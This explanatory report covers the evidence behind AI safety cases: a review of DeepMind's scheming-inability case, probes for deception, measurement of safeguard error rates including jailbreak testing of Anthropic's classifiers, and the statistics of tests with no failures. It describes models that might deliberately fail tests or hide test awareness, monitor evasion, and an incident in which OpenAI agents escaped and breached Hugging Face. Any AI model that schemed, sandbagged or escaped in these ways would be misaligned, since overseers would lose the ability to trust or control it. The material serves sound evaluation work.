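### The external review

Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues reviewed the case using the Assurance 2.0 method, which Bloomfield helped to develop. Each worked about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and noted doubts. The team then examined the scope of the claim, built its own model of the deployed system, listed routes to severe harm, searched for defeaters and weighed the evidence.

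For the weighing, they used the idea of a likelihood ratio but kept the answers in words, because they considered numerical values too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. The ratings were:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
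| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The reviewers judge that the evidence moderately supports claims about the tests but only weakly supports claims about the model in deployment, for reasons close to the gaps described above. Nine of the 11 awareness tests check much the same thing, so the reviewers count the set as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail the tests because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. And DeepMind mostly tested the model alone, which is one of the 11 components the reviewers identify in a deployed system. In deployment, instructions, stored memory and connected tools could supply information that the model lacked in the test.

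The reviewers also challenged the first branch of the argument, that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Their main counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Causing it required no stealth, only access to a privileged update channel. The outage was an accident, but a schemer with the same access could submit the same update and call it a mistake, so the example weakens the claim. A second example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012, is less persuasive because it falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm of $1 billion or at least 100 deaths.

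They then wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. One is that DeepMind assumed human oversight would be as strong for AI as for staff, even though an AI works faster and can produce more than anyone can review. Another is that testing a product is never enough without assurance about the organisation behind it, including how it controls changes to the model and protects its test software from tampering.

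The counter-case most relevant to test evidence is that DeepMind's evaluations cannot show that a model lacks strategic awareness. The reviewers find the reasoning circular, because a model with some strategic awareness might deliberately fail tests designed to detect it, and DeepMind can take the failures at face value only by assuming that the model lacks this awareness. They add that the most critical systems in other industries need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which black-box testing alone cannot demonstrate.

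No safety case built only on behavioural tests could meet that last standard, however good the tests were. The standard is appropriate if DeepMind relied on the case to deploy the model, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether it had. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, while DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judge the case much more favourably as research. They praise its clear claim, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release them publicly, and they find it unusually explicit about its own possible defeaters. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field.

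DeepMind clarified the intended top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The review doesn't report any response to its findings.

DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers accidents, misuse and much else that nobody tested. The most useful correction, and an easy one, would be to claim only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably cover its tracks or evade a monitor in the tests DeepMind ran. That claim would have moderate support, though it would justify far less.

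### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu make a similar complaint about AI regulation. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and argue that regulators increasingly want assurance about properties such as hidden objectives, but accept test results and paperwork that cannot provide it. They call this "fragile assurance". A safety claim is fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. DeepMind's release of its tests helps with reproducibility, but on the reviewers' ratings its broad claims would still be fragile because the evidence is the wrong kind to support them.

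To address this, they propose adding evidence from the model's internals, since two models with identical outputs might still differ inside. In their proposed pilot scheme, developers would provide three kinds of evidence. The first comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a concept, such as deception, in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The second comes from activation patching, which replaces some of those numbers to see which ones drive a behaviour. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce each result in a secure computing environment and publish a report whatever the outcome.

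Seth and Sankarapu cite *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) to show that probes can work. In scenarios where a model had something to conceal, those probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Seth and Sankarapu don't specify which harmless responses the 1% was measured on, which a developer would need to know before expecting the same rate on other traffic.

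Other probes have done much worse at the same false-positive rate. Seth and Sankarapu give AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probes they cite. A probe for falsification in *AgentDecept* (2026) scored 0.979, within that range, but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate and 56.8% at 2%. The set-ups differ, because *AgentDecept* replayed transcripts from Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations, so the probe had no access to Gemini's internals.

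Both results are possible because AUROC summarises performance over every threshold, while a monitor has to use a threshold at which false alarms are rare. The proposed pilot would require a probe to reach an AUROC of 0.95, but a probe like the one in *AgentDecept* could pass and still miss four out of five cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The pilot would do better to require a minimum catch rate at a stated false-positive rate.

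Probes can still add to what we learn from reading the model's output. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor model that read the text. The probes did far worse on the smallest models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that deception takes several forms and that a probe matched to one form can do better than a general probe. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. A catch rate measured on one form of deception is therefore weak evidence of the catch rate on another.

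In the sandbagging game, the probes correctly flagged one sandbagger as deceptive but also wrongly flagged non-sandbagging models that behaved oddly. The blue team found the results hard to trust.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such methods can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. A developer would need to detect this to interpret a clean test record. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and to keep the subject out of its reasoning. They then applied ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool for interpreting activations, without any information about what the sign meant. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

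The sign is an imperfect label. After the model was told that it belonged to the family of models that use the sign, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but to only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and about 15% in ordinary chats. It was mostly reacting to questions that look like an exam, and this kind of recognition ought to be among the easier ones to find.

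Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability, the study of model internals, is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, so a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception. Secure environments also can't yet run some of the proposed tests on the largest models. They think the strongest objection to their scheme is that it might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another that looks more scientific. They hope that agreement between three separate kinds of evidence would guard against this.

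The pilot is also limited by its design, because it accepts only claims that a model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. A developer could pass every part of the pilot and still have no evidence that the model lacks a hidden objective. If the pilot fails to produce reproducible evidence, Seth and Sankarapu propose that regulators ask developers for narrower claims.

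## Efficacy evidence: measuring how often a safeguard works

Developers can test a safeguard more directly than they can test a model for hidden objectives. They run harmful and harmless cases through it and count its mistakes on each kind. Most of the difficulty is in deciding beforehand what counts as a failure, where to get the cases, who labels them and how sensitive to make the safeguard.

### Defining the event

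The developer first has to choose a unit for counting the safeguard's failures. For a filter on an AI assistant, this could be a message, a session or a user. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful messages and its misses are independent. Someone who sends three harmful messages and needs answers to all of them gets all three through 0.1% of the time. If any one answer is enough to do harm, the same person succeeds 27% of the time.

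The definition also has to specify how bad an outcome must be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company paid outsiders to try to get past an early version and obtain answers to ten test questions. Nine of their 113 reports contained useful answers to more than six questions when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give, but no report answered more than five when it needed the same detail.

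A test case should also be one where the safeguard is needed. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the attackers' prompts against several versions of the system. The model gave harmful answers to about 14% of them with ordinary safety training alone, and to 0.5% with the classifiers added. About 86% of the prompts failed without the classifiers, so the classifiers' miss rate should be calculated from the other 14%. They missed roughly 0.5 in 14, or one in 28, rather than one in 200. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) urge AI companies to publish test results from both before and after they add safety measures, and readers need both to do this calculation.

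Finally, the developer has to decide how much of the system the claim covers. One report to Anthropic seemed to show a completely successful attack. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the attacker. Sharma and colleagues reasonably don't count this against the classifier, but it would be a miss in a safety case claiming that the safeguard keeps harmful text from users. Any harm that happens while the safeguard is switched off would also be a miss. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in began during evaluations in which its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running.

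### Collecting and labelling cases

The false-positive rate is usually easier to measure, because ordinary traffic is plentiful and nearly all of it is harmless. A developer can run the filter in the background on a million real sessions, record which ones it would have flagged, and read only those. Even before that review, the share of sessions flagged gives a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate, because false flags are only some of the total. The filter in the earlier two-by-two table flagged about 109 of 10,000 sessions, so its false-positive rate couldn't be much above 1.1%.

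The false-negative rate is harder to measure because harmful cases are rare. If one session in a thousand is harmful, a developer has to read about 500,000 sessions to collect 500 harmful ones. Searching with the filter would be quicker, but it would find only the cases it already catches. Testers therefore usually write the harmful cases themselves, so the measured rate depends on which cases they think of.

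Evaluators have to label the cases without relying on the safeguard's response. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a way to ensure this for "gates", programs that check an AI agent's work and decide whether the task is finished. The method starts with work that meets its requirements and damages it with a fixed type of edit, such as emptying a file. The type of edit determines the label before the gate runs.

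Without this rule, a tester might discard every damaged file that the gate accepts, reasoning that damage the gate didn't detect can't have mattered. The discarded files would be exactly the gate's misses, so the measured miss rate would be zero however bad the gate was.

Labels fixed in advance can still be wrong. In one round, the gates accepted 21 of 67 files labelled defective. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared each of the 21 with its written requirement and found that 7 were not defective. For example, one requirement banned fixed delays in test code, and the edit met it by removing the delays along with everything else. Excluding the 7 from both counts left 14 misses in 60, or 23%. A developer who makes this correction should also recheck some of the apparent catches, because any mislabelled ones left in the denominator make the miss rate look lower than it is.

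Some labels need human judgement. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tests software that allows an agent's action, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. After the software's decisions on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation were frozen, two people labelled the cases independently, without seeing those decisions. They agreed on all 150, which is reassuring about the labels but may also mean that few of the cases were difficult.

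### Setting the threshold

Most filters give each case a score and flag anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases and also flags more harmless ones. A hypothetical filter, tested on 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless sessions, might perform like this:

| Threshold | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 3,000 of 100,000 (3%) |
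| 0.5 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 of 100,000 (1%) |
| 0.8 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 100 of 100,000 (0.1%) |

A safety case has to report the filter's miss rate and false positive rate at the same threshold, which should be the one in use. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully write that the filter misses as few as 4% of harmful sessions and flags as few as 0.1% of harmless ones, even though no single threshold achieves both.

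The best setting depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking 3% of harmless requests would annoy a lot of users, but sending 3% of them to a more careful check might be fine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system in which a first stage that used little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier. The system as a whole flagged only 0.05%. In contrast, the prototype that Anthropic's paid attackers faced in the 2025 study refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, because its designers had prioritized robustness.

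For their later system, Sharma and colleagues capped the false-positive rate on several sets of requests and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. After choosing a threshold, a developer should keep it fixed and measure both the false-positive rate and the share of attacks caught on fresh cases. Otherwise the result partly reflects how well the threshold happens to fit the cases used to choose it. For example, Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers and picked the weights that minimised successful attacks on the test set, which makes the combinations look more effective than they are. The effect was probably small for their best pair, since equal weights did almost as well.

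A threshold that gives one false-positive rate on test data may give another in use. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it refused 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic. An average rate can also hide much higher rates for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a chemist might encounter them far more often than the average user.

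### Counting both kinds of error

Bhardwaj and colleagues report two error rates for a gate. The false-accept rate is the share of defective work that the gate passes, which corresponds to a filter's false-negative rate. The false-reject rate is the share of correct work that it refuses, which corresponds to a filter's false-positive rate. Either rate alone can mislead. Like the monitor that flags everything, a gate that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero. A gate that accepts everything has a false-reject rate of zero, and they consider this gate worse because it also certifies broken work as finished.

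Each rate needs its own denominator, as in their results:

| Test cases | Defective work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical edits, after repairs to the gates | 0 of 171 | 0 of 62 |
| Edits written by AI agents, after repairs | 0 of 38 | Not measured |
| A new family of mechanical edits | 14 of 60 | 0 of 35 |

The middle row has no false-reject rate because all 38 edits were harmful, so the gates had no correct work to reject. "0 false rejects" would have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it as a good result. A developer who tests a filter only on attacks should likewise report its false-positive rate as "not measured".

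Test cases can also drop out of the count. In an early run, 84 of 233 cases produced a message that the gate couldn't run. Bhardwaj and colleagues traced these messages to checks that reported their own failure when the agent's file was empty or malformed. The miss rate excluded those 84 cases and looked perfect. A report should state how many cases went in, how many got a verdict and what happened to the others.

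People can overlook the false-reject rate of a gate. Before building their test set, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faults by hand. The gates' documentation had disclosed three of the four that let bad work through and neither of the two that refused good work. Six faults are too few to establish a pattern, but the researchers plausibly explain that someone who writes a check thinks about what it might miss and rarely about legitimate work it might refuse. A new gate also lacks the ordinary traffic that would reveal this kind of error in a filter on a busy service.

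### Where the harmful cases come from

Developers can generate harmful cases with software, ask experts to write them, or replay real incidents.

Synthetic cases are easy to produce and come with labels, but they tend to resemble the cases the developer already had in mind. The first row of the table above is an extreme example. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already used the same edits to find and repair faults in the gates, so the 0% miss rate mainly shows that they had fixed the faults those edits could reveal. They then froze the gates and tried edits that kept a document's structure but removed its content, and the miss rate rose to 23%. For example, the gate accepted a contract that had every required heading but no text underneath. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases.

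Adding more synthetic cases labeled by a programmed answer key can't reveal where people would disagree with the key. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran their software on 60,000 such cases and observed no action that it wrongly allowed. On the 150 cases with human labels, the rule-based systems they tested were conservative, and a general-purpose language model came closer to the annotators' decisions.

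Experts can study a safeguard and adapt to it, but their results depend on who they are, what they earn and what the developer asks them to do. In the 2025 Anthropic programme, more than 30 reports answered the easiest of the ten questions at half detail, but only four answered the hardest, so a different choice of questions would have produced a different success rate. The attackers also qualified for payment at half detail, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Paid attackers probably try harder than most people who misuse a chatbot and less hard than a well-funded group with months to spend, so their success rate may be higher or lower than that of real attackers.

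The people who built the safeguard are a poor choice of experts to attack it, because they will mostly write the attacks they designed it to stop. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead had five AI agents read what each check was for, but not its code, and then write defective work. This exposed 16 faults, four of them in a check that the mechanical edits couldn't test because its requirement concerned the relationship between two files.

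Replayed incidents are realistic, but they are few and include only those that somebody noticed. The developer has usually also changed the safeguard in response. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI replayed its agents' recorded behaviour through its strengthened monitors. NDTV Profit reports that the monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. This suggests that the same incident would now set off an alarm, but it is a single case, OpenAI had improved the monitors because of it, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current traffic alongside tests on recorded incidents.

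A safety case should give a separate miss rate for each source of test cases. Suppose a filter misses 2% of 9,000 synthetic cases and 30% of 100 expert-written ones. The pooled rate is only 2.3% because the developer generated so many more synthetic cases.

### Misses that nobody reviews

Testing a filter on real traffic avoids the problem of invented cases, but reviewers who read only the sessions it flagged never see the ones it missed, so its recall appears to be 100%. This is called verification bias in medical testing, where doctors often give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive.

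The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged sessions as well. Suppose that a filter processes 1,000,000 sessions and flags 10,000, and that reviewers confirm 200 of those as harmful. They then read a random 5% of the other 990,000, which is 49,500 sessions, and find 3 more harmful ones. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Each sampled session stands for 20 unflagged sessions, so 3 finds imply about 60 misses.
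2. The total number of harmful sessions is then about 200 + 60 = 260.
3. The false-negative rate is about 60 in 260, or 23%.
4. The false-positive rate is about 9,800 in 999,740, or 1%.

The 23% is very uncertain because it depends on only three harmful sessions found in the sample. If harmful sessions turn up in the sample at random, a count of 3 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the true average. Multiplying by 20 gives 12 to 175 misses, which puts the false-negative rate between 12 in 212 and 175 in 375, or roughly 6% to 47%. The safety case should report this range along with the 23%.

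The audit is still very useful. Before it, the developer had no evidence against a false-negative rate of 80%, which would mean 800 misses. At that rate, a 5% sample would contain about 40 misses, so finding only 3 would be almost impossible.

A larger audit narrows the range slowly. If the reviewers read 20% of the unflagged sessions and found 12 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 23%, with a range of about 13% to 34%. But they would have to read 198,000 sessions. At a minute each, that would take 3,300 hours, compared with 825 hours for the 5% sample.

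A developer can save effort by sampling more heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common, and giving each miss found there less weight. This method is poor at finding harmful sessions that the filter scored as completely innocent, so part of the audit should still sample low-scoring sessions at random.

Audits are also sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly mark one in 10,000 harmless sessions as harmful, a sample of 49,500 will contain about five such errors, more than the three sessions that are actually harmful. A second reviewer should check each session marked harmful, and neither reviewer should see the filter's score.

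OpenAI said in October 2026 that it reviews a random 5% of the activity that its first screen passes.

Random audits work less well as the harm becomes rarer. If only one unflagged session in a million involves a serious attempt to make a weapon, a sample of 49,500 has about a 5% chance of including one. Developers who worry about such cases have to rely mostly on adversarial testing.

### What Anthropic measured

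Anthropic's two studies of its Constitutional Classifiers combine measurements on real traffic with adversarial testing. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

The best-known results of the 2025 study come from two different systems. Attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range: 3,242 to 7,417) on the prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic. None of their reports answered all ten questions, even at half detail.

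The low false-positive figure comes from a later system with a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran it on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, where it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. To estimate how often it missed attacks, they tested it on 5,681 generated attack attempts of kinds they had left out of its training, and it blocked about 95% of them. The abstract calls one system "early" and the other "enhanced", but a hurried reader could easily conclude that a single system had withstood thousands of hours of attack while barely raising the refusal rate.

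The 2026 study avoids this problem by testing the same system on real traffic and against attackers. Anthropic ran the new classifiers in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and they flagged 0.05% of it. This figure counts all flags, correct or not, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher. Separately, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one "high-risk" attack. Cunningham and colleagues define this as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

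They compare this system with three others:

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then an accurate one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| The final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the table shows a smaller improvement over their own version of the older design. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. Its main advantage is that it needs about an eighth of the computing power of the two-classifier system.

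The last system also has the lowest rate of discovered attacks, at 0.005 per thousand attempts. With so few discoveries, this is weak evidence that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier system, 198,000 independent attempts would produce no more than one high-risk attack about 48% of the time, or about 12% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the 2025 design. Anthropic also changed the payments and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two systems, which makes comparisons with the first two less certain.

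A discovery rate divides the number of attack methods found by the number of attempts testers made, including their failed experiments. It is useful for comparing systems under similar attack, but a safety case can't use it as a false-negative rate, because neither number counts harmful requests in real use. Even when the rate is one attack in 198,000 attempts, someone who learns that attack can use it repeatedly and may get most of their requests through. The number of successful requests then depends on how many people know the attack and how soon Anthropic blocks it, which the test didn't measure.

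Adversarial testing also cannot establish that no better attack exists. In the paid programme, nobody found a single method that got the two-classifier system to answer every question at the required level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal attacks on the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result was correct for the people who took part, so a safety case that cites such a result should describe who they were, how long they spent and what they were trying to achieve.

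## What a test with no failures can prove

A model or safeguard that passes every test may still fail in use. When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons claimed zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a short article for doctors, points out that a complication missing from a series can still happen later. Statisticians can use the number of operations or tests without a failure to calculate an upper limit on the likely failure rate.

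### The upper confidence bound

If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 2% of the time would pass 300 trials in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so 300 passes without a failure are good evidence against a 2% failure rate. They are hardly any evidence against a 0.1% failure rate, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 74% of the time.

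The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen exactly 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

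| Clean trials | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic for small tests. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(n + 1.7), which gives 25.6% for ten trials. For a test of several hundred prompts the difference doesn't matter.

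After 520 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. If the true rate were above that, fewer than one in 20 such tests would have no failures. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what else the reader knows about the model. Nor is 0.57% the best guess at the failure rate, which may be far lower.

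### Why near-duplicate prompts count for less

The formula multiplies together the chances of passing each trial, which is correct only if the trials are independent. This means that, for a given failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't change the chance of failing another.

Suppose a test of 520 prompts consists of 20 templates, each in 26 wordings. If the model always treats the wordings of a template alike, the test amounts to 20 independent trials, and the bound is 14% instead of 0.57%. Usually the results for a template agree only some of the time. Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) measures how strongly results within a template agree, from 0 to 1. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 26 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.5,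 so the effective sample size is about 149 and the bound rises to roughly 2%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this is an approximation and recommends publishing both the exact bound for the full count and a bound from a model of the clustering. Kaur also gives an example of how unclear the count can be. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, making 1,640 responses, and the card didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users because responses are what they receive.

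Trials are even easier to overcount when the attackers are human. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different person, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over from the first.

Independent trials also have to come from the right population. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test, so a model could pass every one of them and still fail on most of what users send. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The sets therefore don't represent ordinary traffic, though they were never meant to. They might still resemble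 real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### How far a clean result should move opinion

A bound limits the failure rate, but it doesn't tell readers how far to change their opinion of the model. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which Kaur calculates for two candidate rates:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

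Here the unacceptable model's likelihood is in the numerator, so a ratio closer to 0 is stronger evidence for the lower rate. For 520 trials with no failures and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A reader who began at even odds would end with a 56% probability that the model has the lower rate. The same 520 trials give much stronger evidence when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, because the ratio is then about 0.07.

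Kaur's term for the most that one result can change the odds, given a fixed testing budget, is the "evidential ceiling". For a clean result, the developer can calculate it before running a single test. This table gives the number of clean trials needed for various purposes, with the acceptable rate always half the unacceptable one:

| Purpose | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
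| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Bring the 95% bound down to the unacceptable rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

(The preprint's first version gave 457 where the table has 458, because it rounded 457.06 down.)

The factor a developer needs depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds are even beforehand, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 100. Reaching that factor takes 915 clean trials at a 1% failure rate, which is practical, and 92,097 at 0.01%, which usually isn't.

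If the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test of 100,000 trials with no failures shifts the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur argues that developers with a budget of that size should then stop enlarging the test and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't say which harms are that rare, because the rates for the most catastrophic ones are largely unmeasured.

These figures depend on comparing each failure rate with half that rate. At 1%, shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean trials, but it would take only 230 if the acceptable model never failed. A safety case that quotes a likelihood ratio therefore has to state both rates.

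Kaur also points out that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. In a test of 520 prompts, this happens when the failure rate that counts as unacceptable is above about 0.13%. If that rate is 1%, a tester should expect about five failures from the unacceptable model and two or three from the acceptable one. Seeing only one failure is therefore evidence for the acceptable model, and seeing none is stronger evidence for it. But if the claim is that a model cannot do something at all, one confirmed success refutes it, however many other trials produced none.

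### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur then applied the formulas to eight published test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough for zero failures to bring the 95% bound below 1%, but none is large enough to bring it below 0.1%. A model that fails on an average of 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time, and all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time.

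The suites are worse at comparing two models. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference and the largest suite has a 59% chance. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

The audit uses only each suite's size, and Kaur assumed the failure rates. Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful outputs. XSTest's 250 prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes could establish under good conditions, but doesn't assess the quality of the suites.

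Improving a test's method can provide more evidence than making the test larger. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns would shift the odds by less than a factor of eight.

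Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability and could use them to measure the 90%, but almost never report the result. The other figure is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If a developer can establish only that this figure is at most, say, 20%, using 20% in the calculation will understate the evidence, which is the safer error. The 90% would be too high for a model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, because the known-capable model may not have done so.

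### Concluding that a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the question as a hypothesis test. The developer picks a threshold, such as success in 1% of attempts, and assumes that the model's true rate is at or above it. The developer may reject that assumption only if the observed number of successes would be improbably low for a model at the threshold. A model with too little testing therefore stays classed as dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case requires.

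By the standard binomial calculation, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% after 299 trials with no successes, 473 with one or 628 with two. The developer has to choose the number of trials and the number of successes allowed in advance. Someone who runs 299 trials, sees one success and then runs another 174 has had two chances to pass, so the chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1% can exceed 5%.

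A plan also needs enough power, which is the chance of clearing a model whose true rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.1%, a model has a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success, and a 92% chance of getting through 473 with at most one. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, its chance under the first plan is only 22%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi conclude that several widely cited evaluations reporting an absent capability had too little power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

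They also propose a sequential version, which checks the evidence after every trial and can stop early. They calculate that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. A simple form of it could work like this for a 1% threshold:

1. Choose a comparison rate that would be comfortably acceptable, such as 0.1%.
2. Start a score at 1. Multiply it by about 1.009 after each trial without a success (0.999/0.99), and by 0.1 after each success (0.001/0.01).
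3. Conclude that the rate is below 1% if the score ever reaches 20. A model at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of this, however long the test runs.

If there are no successes, the developer can stop after 332 trials, compared with 473 for the fixed plan that allows one success. If there is one success, the developer needs 587 trials.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the comparison rate in step 1. Choosing 0.5% instead of 0.1% raises the number from 332 to 595. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of testing for automated driving, criticises an earlier proposal for choosing this rate arbitrarily. It also warns that both rates may have to be stricter than the acceptable rate for the test to keep its stated error rate.

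The more capabilities a developer tests for, the more likely it is to wrongly clear at least one. If 20 capabilities were all exactly at the threshold, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would wrongly clear at least one of them 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the 5% equally among the tests. Each capability is then tested at the 0.25% level, which requires 597 clean trials instead of 299.

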